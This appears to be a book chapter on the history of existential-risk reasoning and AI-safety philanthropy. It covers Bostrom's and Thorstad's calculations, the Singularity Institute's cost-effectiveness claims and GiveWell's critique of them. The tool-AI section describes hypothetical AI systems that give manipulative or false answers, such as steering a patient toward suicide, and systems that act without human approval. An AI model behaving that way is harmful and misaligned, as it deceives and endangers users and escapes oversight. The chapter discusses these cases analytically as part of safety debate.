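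Bostrom estimated that every second of delay prevents more than ten trillion lives. If future people could exist as minds running on computers, his estimate rises to about 10²⁹ lives a second. He cared less about the exact numbers than about how large they were.

The obvious conclusion is that donors should pay for faster technology, since bringing settlement forward by one second would outdo any health charity. Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. A delay wastes some of the time available, while extinction wastes all of it, and galaxies last for billions of years. Suppose that the supercluster can support people for one billion years and that humanity has a 75% chance of reaching it:

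- Settle now: 75% × 1,000 million years = 750 million expected years
- Wait 13 million years and raise the chance to 76%: 76% × 987 million years = 750 million expected years

Bostrom argued that raising humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth delaying technological development by "over 10 million years". He reasoned that any effect on the chance of survival will outweigh an effect on timing, because people can speed up or slow down technology only by years or decades. He concluded that for a utilitarian who accepts the total view, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

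Bostrom's reasoning removed one motive for the race that Yudkowsky had proposed in 2000. Someone who accepts it can still want superintelligence soon, but only if an early arrival makes humanity more likely to survive.

### If only living people count

Many people reject the total view, so Bostrom also worked out what follows on a person-affecting view. Sudden extinction would then be bad because the six billion people alive in 2003 would each lose an average of 40 years of life. He placed this in "the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. The comparison is reasonable, since cutting the risk by one percentage point would save an expected 60 million people, a little more than the number who die in a year from all causes. A donor with this view should take extinction very seriously, but would need detailed calculations to decide whether to fund its prevention or something else.

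Bostrom then added that some people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the riches of a spacefaring civilisation, if medical advances halted ageing. He argued that forecasts of technology are too unreliable for anyone to put the probability of this below about 1%. If the benefit to those people is astronomically large, even a 1% chance of it is a huge reason to prevent extinction.

This step is much weaker than the rest. The poor record of forecasters is a reason to avoid certainty, but it does not establish a minimum of 1%, and it also counts against the forecasters who predicted an end to ageing. As Bostrom admitted, extra wealth may do little for people whose needs are already met. The step also gives donors a reason to hurry, because people who die of old age before the breakthrough will miss it, just as people who die in a catastrophe would. Donors who accept this step therefore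 have to weigh safety against speed, whereas safety always comes first on the total view.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returned to the problem with numbers. He assumed that the average living person has 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, everyone might face the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of some 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that launching it kills everybody at once. Launching it immediately, as opposed to never, lengthens the average life if:

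(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 97%

Bostrom compared humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The highest acceptable risk of death depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If superintelligence would raise people's remaining years only from 40 to 60, his formula allows a risk of no more than 33%. He also modelled waiting while research makes the technology safer. Most of the best delays were short, and he often favoured moving quickly until the system is ready, then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it.

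In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called this a case for "AI accelerationism" and said he found such a position abhorrent in present circumstances. The formula would justify a machine that was certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2026 paper, mostly develops what he had said in 2003 about donors who count only living people, although it looks like a reversal. He did not retract his earlier conclusion for donors who also count future generations, and he cited it in a footnote. He had planned to analyse timing from their point of view too, but said in his online posting of the paper that he had set this aside for future work that "might never get done".

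### A millionth of a percentage point

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gave a version of the argument that does not involve other stars. Suppose that one billion people live on Earth at any time, that this continues for a billion years, and that each person lives for 100 years:

- Future lives: 1 billion people × 1 billion years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives
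- Value of reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point: 10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives

At $5,000 a life, a donor should be willing to pay $500 billion for a reduction in existential risk too small for anyone to notice. Bostrom called the estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. The $500 billion is the value of the reduction if someone achieves it, and the calculation doesn't cover whether anyone can or how much it would cost.

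Even the value of the reduction depends on some large assumptions, one of which is that a life in the distant future counts as much as a life now. Economists commonly discount future benefits, and at a rate of 1% a year a life a thousand years away counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a present one. Utilitarians usually reject this, since it is hard to see why a death should matter less because of its date. Bostrom's argument can withstand very little discounting, though in 2003 he thought it could withstand some. At 1% a year, a billion years of steady population count for only as much as one undiscounted century, and Bostrom's 100 million lives shrink to ten.

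The argument also assumes that the value of lives adds up, so that the trillionth happy life is worth as much as the first. Someone might instead value variety, which increases more and more slowly as people are added. Bostrom replied that the argument still works if only a significant part of value adds up. This reply is stronger, because if just a thousandth of each life's value adds up, the tiny reduction in risk is still worth 100,000 lives.

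Thorstad (2023), a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, accepted Bostrom's ethics for the sake of argument but disputed his figure for the number of future lives. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* points out that the 10¹⁶ lives will exist only if humanity survives for ten million centuries. Yet many people who consider work on existential risk urgent put the risk of catastrophe in this century at 15 to 20%. If later centuries are just as dangerous, almost none of those lives will ever exist, whatever donors do now.

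Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* supplies a simple model. Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the risk of extinction in every century. If people get through the present century, they can expect 1/r centuries in all, counting this one: five at a risk of 20%, and a thousand at 0.1%. Lowering this century's risk by an amount f, and leaving later risks alone, is therefore worth f × v ÷ r. In Bostrom's example, v is one billion lives and f is 10⁻⁸, which gives:

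| Risk in each later century | Expected lives saved | Most a donor should pay, at $5,000 a life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | $500 billion |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | $50 million |
| 1% | 1,000 | $5 million |
| 20% | 50 | $250,000 |

Another awkward result of the model for fundraisers is that persuading donors the danger is high does not make removing this century's risk any more valuable. At a constant risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect to complete four centuries, or five if all of this century's risk is removed. At 0.1%, the figures are 999 and 1,000. The gain is one century in both cases, because a higher constant risk means there is more to prevent this century but also a shorter expected future to save.

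Thorstad also denies that Bostrom's reduction is small. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century would have to be below about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%.

Space settlement would increase the number of future people, but the argument would still depend on a low risk of extinction. Thorstad examines a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which people start spreading to other stars a thousand years from now, at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, a million dollars spent on preventing extinction does more good than the same sum spent on global health only if the risk stays below about 1.3% a century. Thorstad thinks settlers would fill each new planet before moving on, which would lower that threshold to about 0.15%.

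He also doubts that as many people will be born as there is room for. Women had more than five children on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3, and one projection he cites leaves at most about 30 billion people still to be born. Bostrom's reduction in risk would then be worth at most about 300 lives. Nobody can predict birth rates over thousands of years with much confidence, but Bostrom's assumption of a steady population of a billion is no better supported.

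Thorstad thinks the most promising defence is the hypothesis that we live in what Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad finds the evidence for this hypothesis poor. The movement has a special reason to connect it with AI, because Yudkowsky had argued that a Friendly superintelligence could protect people from all other dangers. If he was right, surviving its arrival might make every later century safe.

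In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) supposes that there is only a 10% chance that humanity could ever reduce its existential risk to almost nothing, and only a 10% chance that people who escape one disaster will live to see that happen. Together these assumptions make preventing a disaster 100 times less valuable. In Bostrom's example, 100 million lives become one million, which still justifies spending $5 billion. This is a strong reply to a model in which the risk never changes, because the model's small numbers apply only if a donor is almost certain that lasting safety will never come.

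A reader who commented on the post noted that the reply requires donors to believe that a dangerous technology could also abolish every other danger, which makes the case less attractive to funders and to anyone who doubts superintelligence. Bentham's Bulldog also appeals to the chance of far larger futures, even infinite ones. An estimate based on a small chance of infinite value cannot help a donor choose between charities because, as another commenter objected, every action has some such chance, so the same reasoning can justify any action.

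### The institute in Oxford

Bostrom had moved to Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow by 2003. There Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, told him that the IT entrepreneur James Martin was planning to fund research about the future. Martin had also produced a documentary in which Bostrom appeared. Bostrom put his case to the university's development office. Staff later described a dinner at which he captivated Martin, although Bostrom remembers no single turning point. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest donation in its history, according to Ough. Oxford used a small part of it to found the Future of Humanity Institute, with enough money for a few people for three years.

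Sandberg (2024) reports in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that Martin believed this would be a "make or break century" of interwoven problems. A donor can believe that without valuing unborn people around distant stars. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, was one of the institute's first researchers. He and Bostrom lodged in Parfit's house.

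The institute at first spent much of its time on the ethics of human enhancement, partly because the European Union funded a project on it from 2006 to 2008. It also studied how to copy a human brain into a computer and how to reason about matters as uncertain as extinction. With a director and three salaried researchers, it produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. Sandberg concedes that the staff sometimes did less relevant work to pay the bills. He quotes an online commenter who said that academic grants forced the institute to work on less important problems, and that private donors might then take that work as a reason not to give.

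Researchers did not have to teach, and over time Bostrom shielded them from pressure to publish in the usual journals. He kept a score for the institute on a whiteboard, apparently updating it at night, and would not explain how he calculated it. In 2008 the institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks, where Yudkowsky was among the speakers and participants estimated the chance of human extinction. The conference and the accompanying book gave people who worked on very different dangers a common subject and brought Yudkowsky's ideas into a university.

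AI became a main subject for the institute later, almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference devoted to AI, where DeepMind's Demis Hassabis spoke and an early manuscript of the book was circulated. It hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to work on the technical side of AI safety. The chapter became *Superintelligence*, which Bostrom published in 2014, the year after Martin died.

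A lack of money kept the institute small in its early years. It closed on 16 April 2024, after 19 years. In its farewell statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. The faculty had barred it from raising money and hiring staff since 2020, and in late 2023 announced that it would not renew the remaining researchers' contracts. This is the institute's side of the story, and Sandberg warns that his history of the institute is neither unbiased nor complete.

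## Lives saved per dollar: the appeal to donors and GiveWell's objections, 2009 to 2013

Bostrom had given donors a reason to pay enormous sums for a small reduction in existential risk, but no way to tell how much their money would reduce it. In 2009 Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, estimated that donations to the institute saved about eight lives per dollar. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell examined the institute over the next three years and then advised donors not to give to it.

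### Eight lives for a dollar

Salamon had worked at NASA before joining the institute, according to Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009). She gave the first and last talks at that year's Singularity Summit in New York, where Forbes (2009) counted more than 800 people and reported a ticket price of $498. Her closing talk recommended rough calculation as a guide to life. Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* describes it as a talk about how long to spend "thinking about what to think about". The New Atlantis (2009) recorded two of her inputs, a 7% risk from AI and about 7 billion lives at stake, and its reporter found the estimates "especially silly". She finished by asking people to fund AI research and the institute.

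A reader later quoted a transcript of the talk beneath a fundraising appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011). In it, Salamon said that half a day of work, or $100, would save "something like 800 lives". She warned her audience not to trust the calculation too much, because it contained many simplifications and guesses, and told them to redo it more carefully if the stakes looked high. But she said she had discussed it with many people and "the bargain seems robust". She thought the result might be ten times lower if superintelligence arrived gradually, but that this would still be an unprecedented amount of good for the money.

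Around the same time, a LessWrong reader with $1,000 to give asked why he should choose the institute over the SENS Foundation, which funds research on ageing. He had so far given SENS about six times as much as the institute, because more money there would clearly pay for more laboratory work. Salamon replied that the institute was "strongly money-limited" and that another $1,000 would pay for nearly a month of a junior researcher's time, to help write academic papers and persuade talented or powerful people to take AI risk seriously. She "very crudely" estimated the return at eight expected lives per dollar, or 8,000 for the reader's $1,000, counting only people already alive. Another reader calculated that, at this rate, $150 would save as many people as Oskar Schindler had. By comparison, GiveWell expected VillageReach, one of its leading health charities, to save lives for under $1,000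 each.

Salamon's comment did not include the steps that led from a 7% risk to eight lives per dollar, but it is possible to work backwards:

- Expected deaths from AI: 7% × 7 billion people = 490 million
- Cost of removing the whole risk, at a constant eight lives per dollar: 490 million ÷ 8 = about $61 million

If $61 million could make superintelligence safe, the problem would have been remarkably cheap to solve. James Martin had given Oxford more than that in 2005.

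Salamon had not said this. Her estimate applied to the next dollar, at a time when few people worked on the problem and the easiest projects had not yet been done. Later dollars would probably achieve less, and removing the whole risk might cost many times more or be impossible. But if returns fall as spending rises, dollars already spent should have done at least as well as the next one. At eight lives per dollar, the institute's 2009 budget of $541,080 would have saved 4.3 million expected lives by lowering the chance of human extinction by about 0.06 percentage points, or about one in a billion per dollar. Nobody can observe a change that small, so the figure depends entirely on guesses about how papers and recruits would affect the people who eventually build the machine.

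A LessWrong post, *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, did set out its guesses. It assumes a 10% risk from AI, and supposes that 100 good papers, at $100,000 each, would win over the 30% of researchers who ignore safety but could be persuaded. If this removes 30% of the risk, the sums are:

- Reduction in risk per dollar: 10% × 30% ÷ $10 million = 3 in a billion
- Lives saved per dollar: 3 in a billion × 7 billion people = 21

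The post gives the answer as "a little over two" lives per dollar rather than 21, apparently because of an arithmetic error. Its author was "instantly suspicious" of such a large result, and rightly so. Both figures are equally hard to check against anything, so a tenfold error is easy to miss.

*Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, by someone else who heard Salamon's talk, gives a fast route to advanced AI a 20% chance and a slow, messy one 60%. Applying Salamon's tenfold discount to the slow route and counting nothing for the remaining 20% reduces her estimate from eight lives per dollar to about two. That would still be far more than GiveWell expected of VillageReach, a health charity, so doubts about the speed of AI progress could not bring the estimate down to that level. It would fall to zero, however, if the institute's work had no effect.

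The figure resurfaced in September 2013, to the institute's embarrassment, when Alexander Kruel, a persistent critic, published the line "8 lives saved per dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" on his blog and attributed it to Salamon. The institute's defenders objected that he had invented the wording, dropped her caveats, and applied to one charity a figure for AI risk work in general. They were right about the wording and the caveats, but Salamon had applied the figure to the institute by name on LessWrong. Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, complained about the missing context but said that he "definitely" disagreed with her claim that the estimate was robust. Salamon accepted this, and said she now thought that the effect of a donation was smaller, "though still high", and would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

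### Pascal's mugging

In a June 2010 GiveWell post about the coming Summit, Karnofsky wrote that he believed AI brought "enormous risks and upsides" and thought it a shame that so many people laughed at the subject, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. In the comments he said he was bothered that the arguments for existential risk charities would sound just as good whatever the facts about the world, the project or its staff. An appeal to the vast number of future lives supports every organisation that promises to protect them, including incompetent ones. Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what would happen if a charity's attempt to prevent the end of life caused it.

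Karnofsky also feared that he was facing Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Yudkowsky had posed in 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an immense number of people if the victim refuses. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but suppose the victim gives the threat a one in a trillion chance of being true, and the stranger threatens a thousand trillion lives. The expected loss from refusing is then a thousand lives, so the calculation favors paying. Choosing a lower probability doesn't help, because the stranger can always name a larger number. The name recalls Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. Yudkowsky presented the mugging as an unsolved problem for theories of rational choice, since nearly everyone agrees that the victim should keep the money.

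The philosopher Nick Beckstead replied to Karnofsky that a small probability alone does not make an argument a case of Pascal's mugging. A voter in an American swing state may have a one in ten million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet voting is reasonable if the result matters to enough people. Beckstead thought that a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly lower existential risk by one in a billion, and that this was enough to justify giving.

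Karnofsky agreed that small probabilities can matter, and said he would pay to avert a one in a billion chance of a billion deaths if he had confidence in the figures. He used "mugging" to mean a case in which he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low, and the reason to pay was that he could not name a number low enough to justify refusing. Beckstead answered that people can know that a probability is above some minimum without knowing its exact value. For example, few people could say how likely copper prices are to soar in thirty years' time, but most would put the chance above one in a thousand.

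This is a fair point about the chance of a catastrophe, but a weaker one about donations. A donor may be sure that AI has at least a one in a thousand chance of destroying humanity and still have no lower bound on the chance that a particular institute's papers will prevent it. Estimates of what donations achieve differed widely. Beckstead's cautious figure for a lifetime of giving, one in a billion, is about the same as Salamon's estimate for a single dollar. Counting only people now alive, Beckstead's figure amounts to seven expected lives saved, fewer than a generous donor could expect to save through health charities. It favours existential risk only for donors who also count future generations.

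### "Hold" or "sell"

In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the institute. They put its costs at around $500,000 a year, including about $80,000 for Yudkowsky and $36,000 for Salamon. Over the previous year it had raised between $500,000 and $700,000, of which Peter Thiel gave $250,000. When Karnofsky asked whether much more money would lead to much more work, the staff said they had no "immediate plans for more funding", but that a project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year once they had the right groundwork and team.

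That answer raised a problem for Salamon's estimate. Little more than a year earlier, she had said that a lack of money was holding the institute back. If that was no longer true, the next dollar would mostly add to a reserve, even if earlier dollars had paid for valuable work. By the summer the institute was nevertheless appealing for $125,000, which a group of larger donors would match. It quoted Thiel, who called the work "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy". One reader, Peter Wildeford, promised to give his money to the institute if the claim of eight lives per dollar was true. Another thought that any rough calculation with a result like that was probably wrong. In January 2012 Karnofsky reported that the institute's representatives now implied that they could use more money but had shown no interest in explaining how.

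Since the staff were not seeking a recommendation, Karnofsky asked whether he should rate the institute, in stock-market terms, a "hold", meaning that existing donors should continue, or a "sell". He accepted many of its most controversial views, including that unfriendly AI was an existential risk, but did not see why this team would be the one to help. He wanted the team to succeed at something that many had tried and few had managed, and suggested inventing something useful and harmless along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation software.

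The staff worried that publishing generally useful discoveries about AI would help others build a dangerous one first. This was consistent with their view of the risk, but the secrecy left donors unable to tell whether the institute had important secrets at all. Both sides rejected Pascal's mugging as a reason to donate. Karnofsky said he would not support the institute on an infinitesimal probability of success, and the staff replied, "Others may invoke Pascal's Mugging on our behalf but we don't." They were therefore claiming a realistic chance of helping, and Karnofsky wanted evidence for it.

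### Jaan Tallinn and the bomb squad

The institute's staff named Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer, as one of their two most impressive supporters. They said he had spent several days around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas, found nobody, and became a donor. This was a modest test, because it lasted only a few days and took place where the institute had most of its friends, but Tallinn had at least looked for opponents. Karnofsky thought that talking to Tallinn might change his own mind. They spoke by telephone in May 2011, then argued by email until late June. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the whole exchange.

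Tallinn said he knew little about the institute's research. He valued it most for having pointed out the problem, and he thought it had enough money for what it was doing. He gave because he put the chance of dying in an AI disaster at a double-digit percentage. He said this made him think like someone with a terminal illness, who will look for a cure even if now is not the ideal time. He also compared the work to defusing a bomb.

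Dario Amodei, a physicist who had joined the call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, doubted the comparison. He thought there might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what people expected, and the actions meant to defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off. Karnofsky pictured people who know nothing about bombs trying to prepare useful ideas for a bomb squad that might not be coming. He thought they would do better to spend their effort on something else.

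Most of the emails concern a program that Karnofsky called "Google Maps AGI", short for artificial general intelligence. Google Maps compares routes and displays the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky imagined a far more capable program that would predict the outcome of every possible action, score each outcome by what the user wanted, and show the user the action with the highest score. Because it would only report its results, its goals would not need to be perfectly designed.

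Tallinn replied that anybody could connect such a program to a second, very simple one that carried out its suggestions. The second program might, for example, keep asking what data to send over the internet in order to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Groups with rival machines would also be under pressure to let the machines improve themselves and act without human approval. Karnofsky agreed that the machine would be enormously dangerous, but he thought the danger would come from greedy or malicious users, who would have no interest in research on Friendliness.

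Tallinn tried to sum up the disagreement in numbers. As he understood it, Karnofsky was at least 99% sure that the first general AI would only make suggestions, that it would have no harmful side effects, and that nobody would use it to create a different kind of AI. Tallinn put the probability of all three at less than 10%, and probably less than 1%. Karnofsky called this summary close enough for their purposes, but thought it even more likely that specialised AI would make the institute's work obsolete first, or that the entire discussion would "seem silly in 50 years". Each believed that the other was relying on a long chain of doubtful assumptions, and neither persuaded the other.

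### Adjusting a rough estimate

In August 2011 Karnofsky set out the general principle behind his caution. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) asks readers to choose between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people trust the older restaurant's score more. BeerAdvocate, a website that ranks beers, accounted for this in its formula by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. The same formula would lower the new restaurant's score to 3.97 and the older one's only to 4.70.

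Charities have no count of reviews, so Karnofsky used the likely size of the error in each estimate instead. A donor starts with a "prior", a view of how much good such actions usually do, formed before seeing the estimate. If both the prior and the error follow a bell curve, then by a result that Amodei worked out for GiveWell:

adjusted value = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + estimate ÷ error variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ error variance)

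The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far values typically stray from the average. The formula is a weighted average in which the more precise number counts for more. Suppose that a typical donation does 1 unit of good, with a standard deviation of 1, and that a fundraiser estimates that a particular donation will do 1,000 units. If the standard deviation of the error is also 1,000, the sum is:

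(1 ÷ 1 + 1,000 ÷ 1,000,000) ÷ (1 ÷ 1 + 1 ÷ 1,000,000) = about 1.001

The spectacular estimate has improved the donor's opinion of the donation by a thousandth of a unit. The result depends heavily on the error:

| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value of an estimate of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 500.5 |
| 10 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1.001 |

Karnofsky applied the same formula to the mugger. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the mugger's claim is worth X with an error of X, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1), or slightly less than 1/X. A more extravagant threat therefore deserves less attention. Donors who instead try to be cautious by assuming that an estimate is 99.99% likely to be worthless still value the claim at 0.0001 × X, which grows without limit as the mugger raises X.

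He had practical reasons too. If donors follow the highest estimate, charities will gain by announcing the grandest goal they can think of and withholding anything that might lower the number. Donors will also have little reason to pay to check a wild guess, since by that guess the money would do far more good elsewhere.

The weakness in this calculation is its use of a bell curve for the prior. With a mean and standard deviation of 1, a donation worth 1,000 is so improbable that no realistic amount of evidence could make a donor believe in one, so the fundraiser's claim fails largely because the prior had already ruled it out. A heavy-tailed prior leaves more room for rare, extreme values. In a crude example, if one donation in a thousand is worth 1,000 and the rest are worth 1, the same rough estimate gives an adjusted value of about 2.6. If further research cuts the error from 1,000 to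 300, the adjusted value rises to about 205, compared with only 1.01 under the bell curve. With a heavy-tailed prior, a rough estimate that is still a poor reason to donate can therefore be an excellent reason to investigate.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded the giving society Giving What We Can, raised this objection in a comment on the post. He agreed that donors should adjust their estimates but said that neither bell curves nor bell curves of logarithms fit cases like the mugging. A LessWrong commenter explained why the adjustment might not defeat the mugger's argument. Under one theory of prediction, worlds with simpler descriptions are more probable. A world where gigantic payoffs are possible takes hardly any longer to describe than one where only small payoffs are, so it is not much less likely. The probability then falls more slowly than the payoff grows, so the largest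 threat still carries the most weight.

Karnofsky replied on LessWrong that a bell curve could still reasonably approximate the expected value of a person's actions, even if the outcome is all or nothing. He did not claim to have a formula for choosing charities. He usually preferred to state his intuition openly, and admitted that following one's gut "can be an excuse for going with what one wants to believe". He said that he was not arguing against expected value as a goal or existential risk charities in general.

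His argument is therefore strong against anyone who treats an astronomical payoff multiplied by a guess as conclusive. It is a much weaker reason to think that work on AI risk does little good, because that conclusion comes from the choice of prior. David Barry, another commenter, showed how much this choice matters. He took a published estimate of $100 per life and assumed it came from near the top of its field. He calculated that a typical charity in that field would save a life for about $260 if charities differed little in effectiveness, and for about $4,500 if they differed a great deal.

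### Three objections and "tool AI"

In May 2012 Karnofsky published his full verdict, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it. GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He made three objections to its reasoning and several more to the organisation. He stressed that the arguments were his own.

Karnofsky's first objection was that a superintelligence built to be Friendly would be extraordinarily dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if anyone switched the machine on, even if the institute believed its proof of safety was airtight and 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked it. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and learn from the results, and cryptographers keep finding mistakes in proofs of security after decades of practice.

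Muehlhauser, the institute's director since November 2011, agreed that the task was very hard and added more ways it could go wrong. But he thought an unfriendly superintelligence was almost certain if nobody tried, so even a small chance of success was worth having. Given the institute's assumptions, this is right. A 90% chance of disaster is a reason not to build the machine only if there is a safer course, and Karnofsky's second objection was that there is one.

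Karnofsky had renamed his Google Maps machine "tool AI". A tool and an "agent" both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but an agent then carries out the action, while a tool explains it to the user. He believed that nearly all existing software worked as a tool or easily could, and that a tool could help people study the safety of agents before they built any. The institute had assumed without argument that a general AI would be an agent. He thought the institute might be making a catastrophe more likely by encouraging people to design Friendly agents.

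Yudkowsky answered in June with *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). His most effective point was that "just make suggestions" does not specify a design. A program needs some standard for choosing what to tell people, and simple standards go wrong. In an example he borrowed from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks a tool for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that death is certain and near, because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost. Rewarding accurate predictions may produce answers like this one, and rewarding good results instead may produce false answers that happen to be useful.

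People could not reliably catch such errors by reading the explanation. A chess computer's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, and a biologist may not be able to check that a recommended DNA sequence will do what the tool predicts. Yudkowsky concluded that a safe tool would need mostly the same specialists as a safe agent, so the institute's work would not be wasted. He also denied that most software is a tool. Cars adjust their own fuel mixture and trading programs buy shares without asking anybody, because human approval is often too slow or adds too little. He did not think the institute had been negligent in passing over tools, since famous AI researchers such as Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy had not thought them the obvious answer either.

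Yudkowsky's reply shows that a tool could be dangerous, but not that it would be as dangerous as an agent, and he allowed that a tool might be the best solution. Muehlhauser had already conceded more than Yudkowsky did on whether the institute should have discussed the idea earlier. After reading a draft of Karnofsky's post, he told him that each complaint was either correct or one the institute had not clearly answered in writing, and he put tool AI in the second group. Later events have supported each side in turn. The chatbots of the early 2020s were much more general than Karnofsky's examples, but they mostly just answered questions, as he had expected. By 2026 companies were also running the same kind of model as agents that complete long tasks by themselves. Tallinn had predicted that competition would push companies to do this.

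Karnofsky's third objection was that the institute's work would matter only if AI jumped suddenly from specialised programs to a general superintelligence. If AI advanced step by step, he argued, people would have much better tools for studying the problem by the time it became urgent, and theories from 2012 would be useless. He compared the institute to someone trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use. He also noted that programmers judged the intelligence of a product such as Siri by how helpful it was, so "intelligent" and "Friendly" might turn out to be hard to separate. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would come to seem meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

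Muehlhauser replied that the case for worrying about AI needed fewer assumptions than critics supposed, because several routes could lead to the same result. He also argued that AI should come before other existential risks because it would probably arrive first, and because he shared Yudkowsky's hope that a Friendly superintelligence would deal with the rest. Karnofsky answered that Muehlhauser had described how good it would be to solve the problem, but not how likely a donor was to be able to help solve it.

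He did not reject the danger itself. He mentioned other common doubts, such as that a superintelligence might prefer bargaining with people to attacking them, just as people have never managed to eradicate mosquitoes despite wanting to. He wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if these had been the only objections.

### The institute as an investment

Karnofsky then asked whether the institute was an organisation donors should bet on. A health charity can repeat a programme that has worked before, but the institute was attempting something new, so he had to judge its people. He found few publications and few impressive endorsements. From the Summit talks of its best-known supporters, Thiel and Kurzweil, he gathered that both disagreed with its central claims. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil expected safety to come from openness and strong institutions.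 The staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but Karnofsky saw no achievements to support this. He enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning but thought they did not prove Yudkowsky was rational, just as writing good essays about basketball would not prove someone was a good player. He also brought up the embezzlement discovered in 2009, which had cost the institute more than a fifth of a year's budget.

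Muehlhauser responded in the comments with a list of reforms made since he joined the staff in September 2011. Before then the institute had no strategic plan, no working donor database and no list of the research problems it hoped to solve, and it had ignored its accountant's recommendations. Now it had all three, published monthly progress reports, and had three or four people regularly checking its bank accounts. He expected more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined. He claimed only that the institute was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

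Yudkowsky added that none of this could have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, saying that most of the changes had cost very little and that much of the advice was in a *For Dummies* guide to running a nonprofit. He had written the list of research problems in 16 hours. "Money wasn't the barrier to doing many of those things", he wrote. As an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, as had other staff, but by 2012 he was happy to ask.

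This is the best available evidence of what a donation achieved in those years, and it is hard to reconcile with Salamon's estimate of eight lives saved per dollar. That estimate assumed that the institute could turn money into useful work efficiently, but the man who took charge two years later thought bad management had been a bigger obstacle than lack of money.

Karnofsky advised donors to withhold their money. He argued that the pressure would help the institute's mission more than a gift. He suggested that anyone determined to give to the cause could put the money in a fund reserved for existential risk and wait for better organisations to appear. Muehlhauser thought it would be easier to reform the institute than to gather donors and researchers around a new one. Karnofsky did call existential risk a promising area and said he would study it further. He later changed his mind about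 AI and helped direct large grants to it.

The institute narrowed its work over the following year. It moved its classes on clear thinking into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, which Salamon ran. It sold the Singularity Summit and, in early 2013, renamed itself MIRI. Karnofsky attended a meeting with Muehlhauser that October and asked who was doing what. In the notes, published by Open Philanthropy (2013), the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell, Muehlhauser describes running research workshops and trying to attract technical people to them. One workshop had led to new work in mathematical logic by Paul Christiano, a young computer scientist. Yudkowsky planned to write up the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps posting the first draft on Facebook.

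## How effective altruism took up AI risk, 2009 to 2015

While Karnofsky was arguing with the Singularity Institute, people who chose charities by their results settled on the name "effective altruism", meaning the use of evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Most of them gave to help poor people abroad, paying for malaria nets and deworming tablets. By the summer of 2015, AI was so prominent at their main conference that a journalist who shared their aims feared it was taking attention away from the poor.

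### Ten per cent of an income

Toby Ord and William MacAskill, both philosophers at Oxford, founded Giving What We Can in November 2009. Its members promise to give at least 10% of their income to the charities that do the most good with it. According to *History of effective altruism*, 64 people joined in the first year and pledged a total of $21 million. The average pledge was about $330,000, which few people could pay except over a whole career.

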